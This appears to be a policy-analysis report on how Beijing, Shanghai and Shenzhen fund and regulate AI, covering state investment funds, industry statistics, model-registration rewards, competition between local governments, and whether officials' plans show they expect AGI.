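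Much of the public money goes through a fund of funds, which invests in smaller funds run by private managers, who have to raise the rest elsewhere. In January 2026 Shanghai's funds of funds for chips, medicine and AI chose 17 smaller funds, six of them for AI (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments*, 2026). The city planned to contribute 4.71 billion yuan toward a total of 22.89 billion, so other investors would contribute nearly four yuan for each yuan from the city. Those investors aren't all private. In the first round, which had a similar ratio, the outside money included public capital (Jin's *Shanghai's IC, AI, and Biomedicine Funds Drive Five-Fold Financing Boost*, 2025).

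This kind of investment is common across China. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* reports that government venture funds invested $912 billion over a decade, with 23% (about $210 billion) going to AI-related firms. It counts 1.4 million such firms, so its definition of "AI-related" must be very broad.

| City | Main AI fund | Reported size | Known city stakes in model developers |
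|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund | Unclear | Zhipu |
| Shanghai | AI industry fund of funds, set up in July 2024 | About 10 billion yuan, over 7 billion committed | MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, some through other city funds |
| Shenzhen | Fund announced in February 2025 | 10 billion yuan | Zhipu, through another city fund |

Beijing's total is the hardest to establish. Dou's *Beijing to Invest up to USD13.7 Billion in AI and Robotics Startups* reports that the city launched a fund of up to 100 billion yuan for AI and robotics, lasting up to 15 years. But the fund in the table had invested in Zhipu a year earlier, so the 100 billion yuan is probably a larger pool of city money.

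Shanghai has the most known investments. One city investor, Guofang Innovation, agreed to invest in MiniMax in November 2023, when it was hard to tell which of China's many model developers would survive. Other city funds led later rounds, according to *Behind this wave of AI companies going public, what really needs attention* (2026), a Shanghai news outlet's article republished by Wallstreetcn. The fund of funds made its first direct investment in March 2025, in the chip designer Biren. MiniMax and Biren both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which will let the city sell its shares.

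MiniMax's prospectus lists Alibaba (13.7%), the game developer miHoYo (6.4%) and Tencent (2.6%) among its main shareholders, so the city's investment did not make it a state company (Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*). City investors may have helped more by reassuring other investors than by providing money. Several founders told the Shanghai outlet that the city's endorsement was worth more to them than its money, and fund managers said other investors often asked for their opinion of a company.

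Officials who invest public money have a strong reason to avoid risky start-ups, because investigators may later blame them for the losses. Shanghai tried to change this with rules that exempt managers from liability in five situations. Officials now also consider a fund's results over its whole life, as well as its yearly performance. A manager at the AI fund of funds said it was worth taking somewhat higher risks on a project with strategic value for Shanghai or the country. A private fund would usually want a higher expected return for taking such a risk.

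There are also smaller funds. Shanghai set up a fund for large models with an initial 1 billion yuan in December 2024 (Jin, 2024, *Shanghai Sets Up Embodied Intelligence, LLM Funds With USD140.8 Million Each*). A 3-billion-yuan fund for models, data and compute followed in July 2025, according to Jin's *Shanghai to Offer USD1.4 Billion of AI Subsidies to Drive Adoption, Innovation* (2025), and Xuhui has 2 billion yuan for young founders. Qianhai promised an AI fund in its measures but did not specify its size.

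### Why several cities own part of Zhipu

Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large models, has shareholders from all three cities. On 1 November 2024 Beijing's AI fund acquired 1.49% of the company, and funds controlled by Shenzhen and by Hubei province invested on the same day. Shen's *Chinese AI unicorn Zhipu adds Beijing, Shenzhen government funds as shareholders* gives Beijing's contribution as 465,090 yuan, but this is almost certainly the nominal value of the shares, since it equals 1.5% of Zhipu's registered capital of 31.07 million yuan. DIGITIMES puts the company's valuation at over 20 billion yuan in September 2024, which would make the stake worth about 300 million yuan.

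In March 2025, Zhuhai's Huafa Group invested 500 million yuan in Zhipu AI, and a Chengdu development zone invested 300 million. Beijing's fund added 200 million in April (Global Neighbours' *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds*). Shanghai's state funds invested $140 million that summer, according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025).

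Cities that invest in another city's company usually want a local benefit in return. Chengdu's zone hoped for the first major AI model in Sichuan province, and the smaller funds in Shanghai's network have brought 37 projects to the city. This competition let Zhipu raise money from several governments without choosing between them. A city's stake in a developer is therefore weak evidence that the city controls it.

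### Lighter regulation inside the zones

Beijing and Shanghai both proposed using their zones to try out new ways of regulating AI. In its 2023 measures, Beijing said it would ask the central government to allow a trial of "inclusive and prudent" regulation in the core area of Zhongguancun, a phrase officials use for giving new products some room before imposing strict rules. Shanghai said only that it would explore innovative regulation inside the relevant clusters. Neither city said which rules it wanted to relax.

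Qianhai's measures propose "regulatory sandboxes", in which a company tests a product under supervision while some rules are suspended or relaxed. They also mention "non-prosecution for compliance", under which prosecutors can drop a case against a company that reforms its conduct.

None of the three cities appears to have reported a trial that exempted a model developer from a rule because it was in a zone. Qianhai's measures expire in January 2027, so little time remains to start such a trial under them.

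The zones do help companies follow the existing rules. Mosu has a guidance centre that advises tenants on issues from data security to algorithm filing, and its operator regularly invites regulators to meet them. Shanghai's internet regulators say they have given individual guidance to more than 100 companies across the city. Beijing's regulators offer a similar service, which they say has cut the average registration time to two months (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Faster registration may matter more than a sandbox to a start-up with little money, but the start-up still has to meet the same standard.

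City officials had limited room to go further because the security assessment and algorithm filing are national requirements, which a city can't suspend without central approval. Developers also needed a sandbox less than the proposals suggest, because the national rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, don't apply to a model that a company develops and tests without offering it to the public.

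## Have the programs worked?

Officials usually judge their AI programs by the size of the city's "core AI industry" and the number of large models that local developers have registered with the internet regulator. Both figures have risen quickly in Beijing and Shanghai. But a city can raise either one without its developers getting any better, and neither measures how much of the growth the programs caused.

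### Industry size

Beijing aimed for a core AI industry of 300 billion yuan by 2025, with growth of at least 10% a year, according to the drafting note for its 2023–2025 plan. The industry passed that size a year early, reaching nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025). A white paper covered by China Daily (2025) forecast more than 450 billion for 2025. Beijing may also have beaten its goal of 45 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026) gives a total of 60 EFLOPS for 2025, though that may include other kinds of computing.

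In January 2026 officials set a much harder target, a core industry of over 1 trillion yuan in about two years, as Wang reports. To reach it from 450 billion, the industry would have to grow by about 49% a year, compared with about 29% in 2025. The city's goal for 2026 is a more modest 550 billion. If Beijing just meets that goal, its AI industry will have to grow by about 80% in 2027 to reach 1 trillion.

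Shanghai reports a larger industry than Beijing. Gao and Sun put it at over 450 billion yuan at the end of 2024, and the city's economy commission estimated over 550 billion for 2025, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026). The commission also announced growth of more than 30%, which is hard to reconcile with those figures, because 30% growth from 450 billion would give 585 billion. Either the commission rounded its estimate well down, or it has since cut the 2024 figure.

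Shenzhen's core AI industry had revenue of about 220 billion yuan in 2025, according to a city official quoted in *深圳去年人工智能核心产业营收约2200亿元* (Luo, 2026). The city's targets for 2026 include over 3,000 AI companies, more than ten of them unicorns (private companies worth over $1 billion), and average growth above 20% a year. *Stakes are raised* (Shenzhen Daily, 2025) reported these targets in March 2025, when the city had over 2,600 AI companies and six unicorns. Eleven months later, the official quoted by Luo also gave a figure of over 2,600, but that count covers only companies above a certain size. The total may have risen, but these figures don't show whether it did.

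| Core AI industry (billion yuan) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Nearly 350 | About 450 (forecast) |
| Shanghai | Over 450 | Over 550 (estimate) |
| Shenzhen | Not given | About 220 |

The three cities' figures for 2025 total about 1.22 trillion yuan. Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, put the whole country's core AI industry at just over 1.2 trillion that year, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). The cities are almost certainly counting companies or sales that the ministry leaves out, since otherwise almost nothing would be left for the rest of China, including Hangzhou, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based. Beijing's development commission describes the capital's 450 billion yuan as about half the national total, but it is less than 40% of the minister's figure, and Shanghai reports more than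 Beijing.

### What counts as "core"

The AI industry has no agreed definition, as Zhu, Geng and He (2026) acknowledge in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* before proposing one. Geng works at the research institute of China's statistics bureau. Their method counts every company in a list of industries. For Zhejiang province, whose capital is Hangzhou, the list includes chip-making, computer assembly, internet access, financial information, digital content for games and online platforms for everyday services. In other industries, the statisticians search companies' business descriptions for about 110 keywords and ask government departments to confirm the matches. The keywords include "deep learning" and "robots", but also "database", "blockchain" and "cloud computing".

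Under these rules, a factory that assembles ordinary computers counts as part of the core AI industry, so higher laptop sales increase the industry's measured size. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen announced their totals without such a list, so it is unclear how similar their methods are.

Revenue estimates differ by a factor of four even among institutions under one ministry. *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (Ma, 2026) reports that a research institute affiliated with Li's ministry estimated the "core AI sector" had revenue of 4.77 trillion yuan in 2025. The institute also calls this category the core industries of the "smart economy", which probably explains much of the gap.

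In 2023, Beijing officials aimed for 300 billion yuan from the core AI industry and over 1 trillion from the wider "radiated" industry that AI would stimulate. In January 2026, they set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the core industry. They could meet part of that target by counting more companies as core, though there is no evidence that they plan to. Shenzhen has a separate target for AI devices, including phones, computers and wearables. It wants that industry to exceed 800 billion yuan in 2026, nearly four times the city's core AI revenue for 2025.

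The 2023 programs focused mainly on large models, which account for a small share of the AI industry's revenue. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, another institute under the ministry, divides the industry into infrastructure, models and applications. TechNode (2025) reports that revenue from models was 31.5 billion yuan in 2024, about 3.5% of the national total. Revenue from applications was 566.5 billion yuan, and its growth came from AI-equipped phones, computers and cars. The whole industry grew by 40% in 2025, according to China Daily (2026), and applications made up 55% of the industry's revenue and infrastructure 38%. That leaves about 7% for models, so their revenue more than doubled. Without that increase, the industry would still have grown by about a third.

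Industry size is also a poor guide to whether companies are making money. Zhu and his colleagues applied their method to an unnamed region and found that revenue rose 11.6% in 2024 while total profit fell 2.1%. The companies selling computing power made a loss.

### Registered models

Counts of registered models are more precise than estimates of industry size. Shanghai had 60 registered models at the end of 2024. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission reports 137 in its account of 2025, and China Daily's *Shanghai rising as leader in AI integration* (2026) gives 139 by 24 December. Beijing's total rose from 183 in late 2025 to 216 by the end of February 2026, according to GMT8 Press. Mayor Yin Yong told Beijing's legislature in January 2026 that the capital had consistently ranked first in the country by number of registered models, according to Xinhua's *Beijing leads Chinese cities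 in number of registered AI models* (2026).

When a company registers a model, regulators mainly check that its output stays within legal and political limits, and they don't rank models by ability. Registration therefore shows that a developer has a working product and some competence in getting it through the review, but totals of registered models count a mediocre chatbot the same as a leading one.

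Many of Beijing's entries are also adaptations of existing models. Of the 201 models registered by early January, developers had built 92 independently and made the other 109 by fine-tuning models that were already registered, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). Fine-tuning, which gives a finished model further training for a new purpose, can produce a useful product, but it needs far less compute and skill than training a large model from scratch. Some of the original models may have come from other cities.

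In *China's AI Landscape*, Zilan Qian analyses more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025 from two official lists, one of generative AI services and one of the algorithms that generate text, images, sound or video. She built partly on earlier work by the consultancy Trivium China and warns that her data are not perfectly clean. The registry misses a lot of progress because developers usually register a model family once and don't file again when they improve it. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two very different models, share one entry. The registry also excludes models for internal company use, military work or foreign customers.

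Qian also found that local governments pay for registrations, which could inflate the totals. Dozens of cities offer one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. MiniMax reported spending about $535,000, or less than 4 million yuan, on renting the compute to train its M1 model. That figure excludes salaries and earlier research, but a reward of 5 million yuan is large enough to influence whether and where a small developer files. Qian advises against treating the totals as a measure of innovation.

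Shanghai's registration total more than doubled in 2025, the year the higher reward was available. But DeepSeek released R1 that January, and Qian found a nationwide surge of new registrations about three to six months later, roughly the time a review takes. The reward may have added to Shanghai's increase, but much of it would probably have happened anyway.

### How much the programs caused

China's AI industry grew by 40% in 2025, by the academy's estimate, while Shanghai reported growth of just over 30% and Beijing about 29%. These figures give little support to the claim by Shanghai's economy commission that policies such as its July 2025 measures drove the growth of the city's industry. If the programs had made a large difference, one would expect the cities with the most generous support to outgrow the rest of the country. However, the definitions differ too much for this to be a proper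 test, and many other places were also subsidising AI.

Beijing's advantages, above all its universities, are also much older than its measures, and a three-year program could not have produced many of the city's AI researchers. Wang reports that Beijing has about 15,000 of them, 30% of the national total, and that it has 148 of the scholars on a list of the world's most influential in AI, over 40% of the listed scholars in China.

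The 2023 programs followed earlier local subsidies for AI. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces the contest between cities to become national AI hubs back to 2017, when local governments responded to the State Council's AI plan with research parks and generous subsidies. We therefore have no period without subsidies to compare with the years after 2023. Other things also changed in 2023. Investors had just learned from ChatGPT what to fund, and national regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI after companies and scholars objected.

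DeepSeek is the most awkward case for the three cities. China's best-known model developer was built in Hangzhou with money from its founder's hedge fund, which shows that a start-up could become a leading developer without help from Beijing, Shanghai or Shenzhen. Its success doesn't show that local support is useless, because Hangzhou has its own program. The city has planned 10 billion yuan of compute vouchers over four years, covering up to 60% of computing costs, according to *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a summer 2026 essay in American Affairs.

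Private companies do most of the work and probably supply most of the money. Qian found that they had dominated the registry since 2023 and that state-owned firms played a secondary role. China Telecom, for example, had five models and China Mobile had three. Investors put more than 95 billion yuan into Beijing's AI industry in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). In the previous three years, the city had spent about 700 million yuan on compute subsidies. The 95 billion includes an unknown amount of state money, but the city's 100-billion-yuan fund for AI and robotics could supply only a small part of it. Spread over 15 years, the fund averages less than 7 billion yuan a year.

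### The case for the subsidies

Even small amounts of government money could matter a great deal to start-ups in 2023, when other funding was hard to find. Singer and Sheehan describe an economy that had grown by only 3.1% the year before, with a property crisis, weak consumer confidence and foreign investment that turned negative. A Shanghai city fund agreed to invest in MiniMax in November 2023, a little over two years before the company's stock market listing. Beijing says its subsidies cut computing costs by more than 15% for nearly 100 companies. Savings of that size could keep a decent developer going until its next round of investment, though they would not make a poor developer good.

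Public money also creates customers for developers. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, a manufacturing zone in the south-east of the city, budgets 100 million yuan a year for "model vouchers". Under the zone's 2026 guide for applicants, a company or public institution that uses a large model can recover half of its bill, up to 5 million yuan. Users still pay at least half, so the vouchers are a better test than most grants of whether customers value what a developer offers.

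The benefit doesn't always stay in the city that pays for it. The zone's conditions require models to have national registration, but not a Beijing developer. When government agencies and hospitals in Shenzhen rushed to adopt DeepSeek in early 2025, they helped a company in Hangzhou. Direct public demand also looks low in the registry, where Qian found only five medical assistants from public hospitals and seven customer-service assistants from state-controlled banks. Public bodies may use many more models internally, but the registry doesn't cover internal use.

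The companies that officials present as successes are the ones that survived. Some might have found private money without the city's help, and the same subsidies may have kept weaker firms alive too long. A researcher could measure the effect of support by comparing, over a few years, applicants that narrowly won it with those that narrowly missed it. City departments hold the applications and the results of expert reviews, so the data should exist, but there seems to be no such study of the three programs. It is reasonable to believe that the programs helped particular firms through a difficult period, but much harder to credit them with the growth of the industry.

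### Competition between local governments

The three cities are also competing with one another and with dozens of other governments. The essay in American Affairs attributes this to the promotion system, in which officials need visible achievements during their time in office in industries that national leaders favour. A policy that seems to work in one place therefore soon appears in others. Compute vouchers, which typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting computing power, have spread from the three cities to Hangzhou, Chengdu, Shandong, Henan and elsewhere. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million.

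Zhao Chengcheng (2025), in *中国人工智能政策关联性及区域差异性研究*, used text mining on 11 central and 84 local AI policies to identify whom each policy involved, what it aimed for and which tools it used. Governments in the east, centre, west and north-east all supported companies mainly with supply-side tools, which include funding, facilities and training. Zhao describes the mix of tools as rather narrow. Because the study covers only policy texts, it can't show whether governments spent money in the same way or what the spending achieved.

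The copying extends to inland provinces and individual city districts. Shaanxi, an inland province with large coal and oil companies, plans an AI cluster worth 100 billion yuan. In Shenzhen, the Bao'an District Government's *宝安区关于打造人工智能创新应用集聚区的行动方案（2025—2026年）* (2025) sets a target of 55 billion yuan and 600 AI companies. Shijingshan, a district of Beijing, proposed its own platform for scheduling compute in a draft AI plan of July 2026, although the city had been pooling compute since 2023.

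Some of this spending may help a city without helping the country. If a reward persuades a company to register its model in Shanghai rather than Hangzhou, Shanghai's total goes up but China has the same number of models. When Hangzhou then raises its own offer, both cities pay more for the same companies. Qian worries about the waste because many local governments are short of money, and Singer and Sheehan note that some were too deep in debt to pay salaries.

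In July 2025, Xi Jinping gave the same warning against duplicate construction that Zhao Zhiyun, the head of a research institute, had given in 2023. According to American Affairs, Xi listed AI, computing power and new energy vehicles and asked whether every province really had to develop them. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen were probably not his main targets, because they have the talent and companies that most provinces lack. The warning doesn't seem to have made them more cautious, since Beijing announced its trillion-yuan target six months later.

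Defenders of the system argue that rivalry lets China try many policies at once and spread the good ones. The history of compute subsidies fits this account. Shanghai offered vouchers to private firms in May 2023 and Beijing announced its first subsidies that July, months before the national planning agency encouraged vouchers in December. The cities have also kept revising their terms. Shanghai, for example, raised its maximum rate from 10% to 30%. But other governments copied the vouchers long before anyone could know whether they had helped, so the policy may have spread because it was popular rather than because it was effective.

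The essay in American Affairs also argues that competition leads places to specialise. Its main example is Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province with cheap hydroelectric power and a mild climate, which has more than 50 data centres and no leading model developers. The essay says that provinces like this found their roles without instructions from the central government. But it also describes a national program, launched in 2022, that sends computing work from the coast to western provinces, and it names Guizhou as one of the places the program pushed to specialise. Guizhou's experience therefore supports the case for central coordination at least as much as the case for competition.

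Beijing's city government has begun to coordinate its districts in a similar way. Its measures on AI agents, issued on 23 July 2026, require each district to choose one priority.

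## Do the programs show that officials expect AGI?

If officials expected human-level AI within a few years, their plans should include preparations for it and so differ from ordinary support for a promising industry. By that standard, the documents from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen give little sign that officials expect AGI soon. They do suggest that some officials, mostly in Beijing, think research towards AGI is worth funding.

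In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic on whether China was racing to AGI. It used the slang term "AGI-pilled" for people who think AI will probably surpass humans at essentially all intellectual work within years, and that this justifies investing heavily now. A city can fund AGI research without holding these views, just as it can fund fusion research without expecting fusion power soon.

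### What a plan for AGI would contain

If city officials were AGI-pilled, one would expect their plans to include at least some of the following:

- a goal for what AI should be able to do, measured against human ability
- a date for reaching it
- money, chips and researchers concentrated on a few teams
- help for people whose jobs disappear
- measures to protect the most capable models from theft and keep them under human control

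A capability goal would be the strongest evidence that officials expect AGI, because few would write one unless they took AGI seriously. The other items can have ordinary explanations. For example, a city might build a huge computing cluster just to give local chip-makers a customer.

Beijing's nearest thing to a capability goal predates its program. Its white paper of February 2023 called for a large model "benchmarked against ChatGPT", according to TechNode's *Beijing city government announces plan to support AI development* (2023), but people could already use ChatGPT when the paper came out. Later goals were about rank or quantity. In the draft of Beijing's 2023–2025 plan, officials wanted the city's AI technology to be among the best in the world. In 2024 they set targets for the number of products, such as 100 industry models, and Wang reports that they also wanted five flagship applications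 at a world-leading level. Shenzhen's main targets for 2026 are for the number of companies and for revenue. In Shanghai, applicants for the 2025 "general AI" projects had to promise technical and commercial results, with no reference to human ability.

The Beijing Municipal Government's industry plan of July 2026 includes a more ambitious aim, to "build high-performance general agents" (构建高性能通用智能体), but doesn't define high performance. The term "general AI" does not appear in the plan, although the city put it in the title of its measures three years earlier.

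All the programs have dates that follow the planning calendar. Under its 2023–2025 plan, Beijing was to become an AI innovation hub of global significance by 2025. In its general plan for 2026 to 2030, the Beijing Municipal Government set a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2030, the same target the State Council had set in its August 2025 "AI+" policy. The target is for how widely people use AI, and the city could reach it with the agents already on sale in 2026.

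### What Beijing's planners forecast for 2030

The economic forecasts in the July 2026 industry plan may be better evidence of whether officials expect AGI than the plan's passages on AI, because planners had no reason to use the forecasts to make a point about AI. Of the plan's 16 indicators, 15 are "expected" values rather than binding targets. The table gives four of them.

| Indicator for Beijing | 2025 | 2030 |
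|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 473,000 yuan | About 580,000 yuan |
| Average yearly growth of the digital economy | 8.7% | About 8% |
| High-value invention patents per 10,000 residents | 180.7 | About 240 |
| Digital share of larger industrial firms' production equipment | 57.9% | 75% |

Under the targets, output per worker would grow by about 4% a year, and the digital economy would grow slightly more slowly than before. These numbers would be far too low if planners expected software to take over most intellectual work before 2030. Officials prefer targets they are sure to meet, so the figures may be lower than what they hope for. Even so, it would be odd to forecast slower digital growth while expecting AGI before 2030.

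The plan also sorts future industries by how close they are to the market. Robots that use embodied AI are in the nearest group. Brain-computer interfaces and quantum technology come next, and the most distant group includes superconductors, computing in space and fusion energy. AGI is not on the list, even though the national industry ministry made general AI one of its four future industries in 2023. Beijing's planners instead put AI among the city's emerging pillar industries, along with green energy.

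### Resources, jobs and security

In its 2023–2025 plan, Beijing promised a special task force to coordinate AI work and allocate resources. Chinese governments set up such groups for many kinds of policy, so the promise does not by itself show the start of a concentrated effort. The annex to the 2026–2030 plan lists 100 major projects. Four have AI in their names, compared with 18 for urban renewal and transport. The plan also spreads the AI industry across the city, with Haidian district at the centre and other districts expected to specialise. At the national level too, The Wire China finds no sign of major investment in an AGI project like the Manhattan Project.

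Computing power is the main exception. ChinaTalk's sceptic argued that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips, and that if people really believed AGI was near, someone would have pooled the country's scattered chips. Within a year, Beijing announced that it wanted a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips. By the sceptic's reasoning, this should count as some evidence that officials believed AGI was near, but it is weak evidence because the city had other reasons to want the cluster. Its data centres were fragmented, and Chinese chip-makers needed large orders.

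Beijing's 2026–2030 plan has one sentence on how AI affects jobs. Officials promise to assess and monitor effects on employment, give early warning of problems, and respond actively to the impact of AI and other new technologies. They also promise to train workers in AI. The passage has no estimate of job losses and no new form of income support. In the July 2026 industry plan, officials want to encourage one-person companies that rely on AI, so they evidently expect AI to change how some people work.

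Elsewhere in the 2026–2030 plan, officials seem more worried about having too few workers. They want to keep the number of people in work stable as the population ages, carry out the gradual rise in the retirement age, and add 100,000 university places. A government that expected AI to replace most office workers within a few years would probably have different priorities. The lack of a detailed plan for job losses is weaker evidence, since the cities had little national policy to follow. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that China had no comprehensive national policies to offset job losses from AI as of August 2026.

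Beijing also offers compute vouchers to open-source projects, and Shanghai pays the developers of popular open-source corpora. Officials who expected a model to soon become a decisive strategic asset would more likely want to keep it secret. The programs contain no provisions for losing control of an AI system, and their safety clauses mostly cover more familiar risks. They also don't address model theft, but this means little because a city would be unlikely to describe its plans for guarding secret models in a public document meant to attract companies.

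### Why analysts disagree

Analysts have drawn very different conclusions from much the same texts. In an October 2025 brief for the Jamestown Foundation, Johnson calls Beijing's measures the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable, and describes a single strategy running from the national leadership down to the cities. In this account, Xi Jinping's 2018 call for scientists to explore the frontiers of AI gave AGI research its political purpose, and local governments then tested ways to pursue it. Johnson cites the founding of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020, Beijing's measures in 2023, competitions in other provinces and Shanghai's 2025 call for projects. Johnson argues that by August 2025 the State Council had brought AGI into its long-term plans for modernising the economy.

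Johnson mainly argues that China pursues frontier research and wide use of AI together. Wide use brings growth and political support, while research could eventually give the country an AGI under its own control. Beijing's measures fit this argument, since they include both research on new paths and hospital software.

If a subsidy for factory software counts as part of an AGI strategy, almost any AI policy supports the theory, and it is hard to imagine what a city without such a strategy would do differently. Johnson also cites the claim by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is a certainty as a sign that the Party-state considers it attainable. But the executive doesn't speak for the government, and he has a commercial interest in making the claim because his company sells AI services.

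Johnson predicted that officials would soon set more prescriptive targets for compute, model capability and the use of agents. Beijing has since set large targets for compute and the use of agents, but its 2026 plans describe capability only in general phrases, such as "internationally leading" algorithms. The prediction was wrong about capability, the only one of the three targets that would have distinguished an AGI strategy from ordinary industrial policy.

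Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Does China care about AGI?*, an essay in his newsletter High Capacity. He finds that local governments use "general AI" to mean almost the same thing as ordinary AI, and that they offer the usual support for compute, data, models and applications but do not mention a radical transformation of society. This is accurate for most of Beijing's 21 measures.

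Chan offers three explanations for why policymakers seem less interested in AGI than China's technology executives are. Many people in China doubt that current methods will lead to AGI, and even the executives tend to give longer timelines than Americans do. Few think the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent lead, since Chinese firms have caught up in other technologies. Policymakers also tend to see AI as a tool for improving many industries, like electricity or the internet.

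He then argues that if the national government were sprinting to AGI, it would import as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could, take over private data centres to pool their compute, and stop companies from releasing their best models openly. He found none of this as of February 2026. The cities' behaviour mostly fits his argument. They pay developers to use domestic chips even when foreign ones would let them train faster, which makes sense for a city building an industry but not for one trying to reach AGI first.

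Open release may become a less reliable indicator of what officials expect. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), leaders of Chinese labs reported no government pressure to close their models, despite public reports that the national government was considering restricting exports of the most advanced ones. Such restrictions would fit a race to AGI but could also come from ordinary concern about trade or security.

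Another problem with Chan's argument is that one of his main sources, a 2023 *People's Daily* article, mixes the modest and ambitious meanings of general AI, so it doesn't show which one officials had in mind. Chan cites it as evidence that the Politburo meant "general" as opposed to "specialised" AI, but the passage he quotes also calls general AI "strong AI" and describes it as able to generalise as people do. The passage's example is a system that combines text, images and speech and uses past experience to solve new problems, which is less ambitious than matching people at everything.

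Some governments in China have paid scientists who openly pursue AGI. In April 2026, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI. That is probably right about their main goal, but it goes too far as a statement about all of them, since Beijing's city government had by then supported an AGI laboratory for more than five years. Chan himself lists that laboratory among several state-backed ones to show that China isn't hiding its interest in AGI.

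To explain this mixture, Qian describes the government as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and thinks its interest comes from Chinese scientists and companies. In her account, they developed their own ideas about AGI, partly because a shortage of chips made approaches that need less compute attractive. They then presented their research in the language of official policy, and some of their ideas reached the people who write national plans. Her best example is Zheng Nanning, a professor who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. He takes AGI to mean machines that sense their physical and social surroundings, act in them and adjust to what happens.

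Beijing's 2026–2030 plan has a similar example at city level. In 2024 Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed the "fusion of generalist and expert" (通专融合) as a path to AGI. Officials use the same four characters in the plan, but to describe a set of models for scientific research. They may have taken the phrase from Zhou or from others who use it.

This is also the weak point in Qian's argument. Scientists' vocabulary in a plan shows that officials listened to them or read the same reports, but not that officials share their expectations. Qian accepts this for robots and other embodied AI, which she thinks the state supports mainly because low birth rates are shrinking the workforce. Her bottom-up account also fits Beijing imperfectly, because the city's leaders guided the creation of Zhu's institute in 2020 and so were involved almost from the start.

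### What official wording can tell us

All three analysts rely partly on the wording of official documents, and the people who write these documents have incentives that have little to do with what they believe.

Local officials are expected to carry out central policy, so they repeat the centre's phrases. In July 2026, Shijingshan district in Beijing opened its draft AI plan by describing AI as the strategic technology leading a new scientific and industrial revolution. This is almost identical to what Xi told the Politburo in 2025, as quoted by Chan. The plan itself covers matters such as a district platform for scheduling compute and a neighbourhood for cultural uses of AI. Its opening does not show that Shijingshan's officials studied the future of AI and reached Xi's view independently.

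The phrase "general AI" spread in much the same way. The Politburo used it in April 2023, and Beijing put it in a title within a month. The premier's 2024 work report included "AI+", according to ChinaTalk, and Beijing had an "AI+" plan by that July. When Beijing's sub-centre drafted its own support for AI in October 2025, it named three higher-level documents it was carrying out. Two had "AI+" in their titles, and the third was the plan for an innovation hub. The city's general AI measures were not among them. Officials were probably following a change in the national slogan rather than losing a belief in AGI that they had held in 2023.

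Institutes and companies also choose their labels to suit the available funding. Two of the competitions that Johnson cites as part of the spread of AGI policy look more like investment promotion. Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" contest for more than 120 companies in Ulanqab, a city that was trying to attract data centres. Anhui's contest drew over 300 teams, and some winners could get provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up there. Adding "general" to the name matched the Politburo's wording and required nothing else of the organisers.

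Research can also be more ambitious than its label suggests. In 2025, the city-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute published research on a system that recorded how AI agents used tools and fed the records back into training. The institute said the system had also discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian regards this as an attempt at recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. Many American developers expect recursive self-improvement to lead to AGI. The institute linked its work to the state's targets for AI adoption and didn't use the term "AGI", so a search for that term in city-funded research would miss it.

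A title also commits nobody to anything, whereas superiors could later check whether a city had met a capability goal. An official who privately expected AGI by 2030 would still have good reason to promise 1,000 success stories from business instead. The lack of capability goals is therefore weaker evidence against belief in AGI than it first appears.

Spending is usually a better guide to what officials expect than wording, but even heavy spending may show only that they had a target to meet. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the national Five-Year Plan, local governments raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without regard for demand.

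### The case that some officials take AGI seriously

These incentives do not fully explain Beijing's support for Zhu's institute. The city helped found it in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT and before the Politburo's sentence on general AI, so city officials can't have been copying a slogan from national leaders. The institute's work on human-like agents also had no obvious market at the time.

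The support has also lasted. According to the institute's brochure, Zhu set up special undergraduate classes in general AI at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021. In 2023 his institute and Peking University established a national laboratory for the subject, and a training program began with the education ministry's backing. The classes are evidence of serious long-term interest. An undergraduate who started in 2021 might not lead a research team until the 2030s, so the classes would be a poor way to prepare for AGI in a year or two.

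Beijing still gives unusually good terms to research that companies are unlikely to fund. Its most generous compute vouchers go to research institutes and are capped at 100 times the limit for newly registered chatbots. Zhongguancun Science City's 2025 draft set the same yearly limit for research on new model designs and brain-inspired AI as for compute subsidies, and offered up to 30 million yuan per research project. The draft may have changed before adoption, but officials were willing to propose spending as much on alternatives to current models as on computing power for those models.

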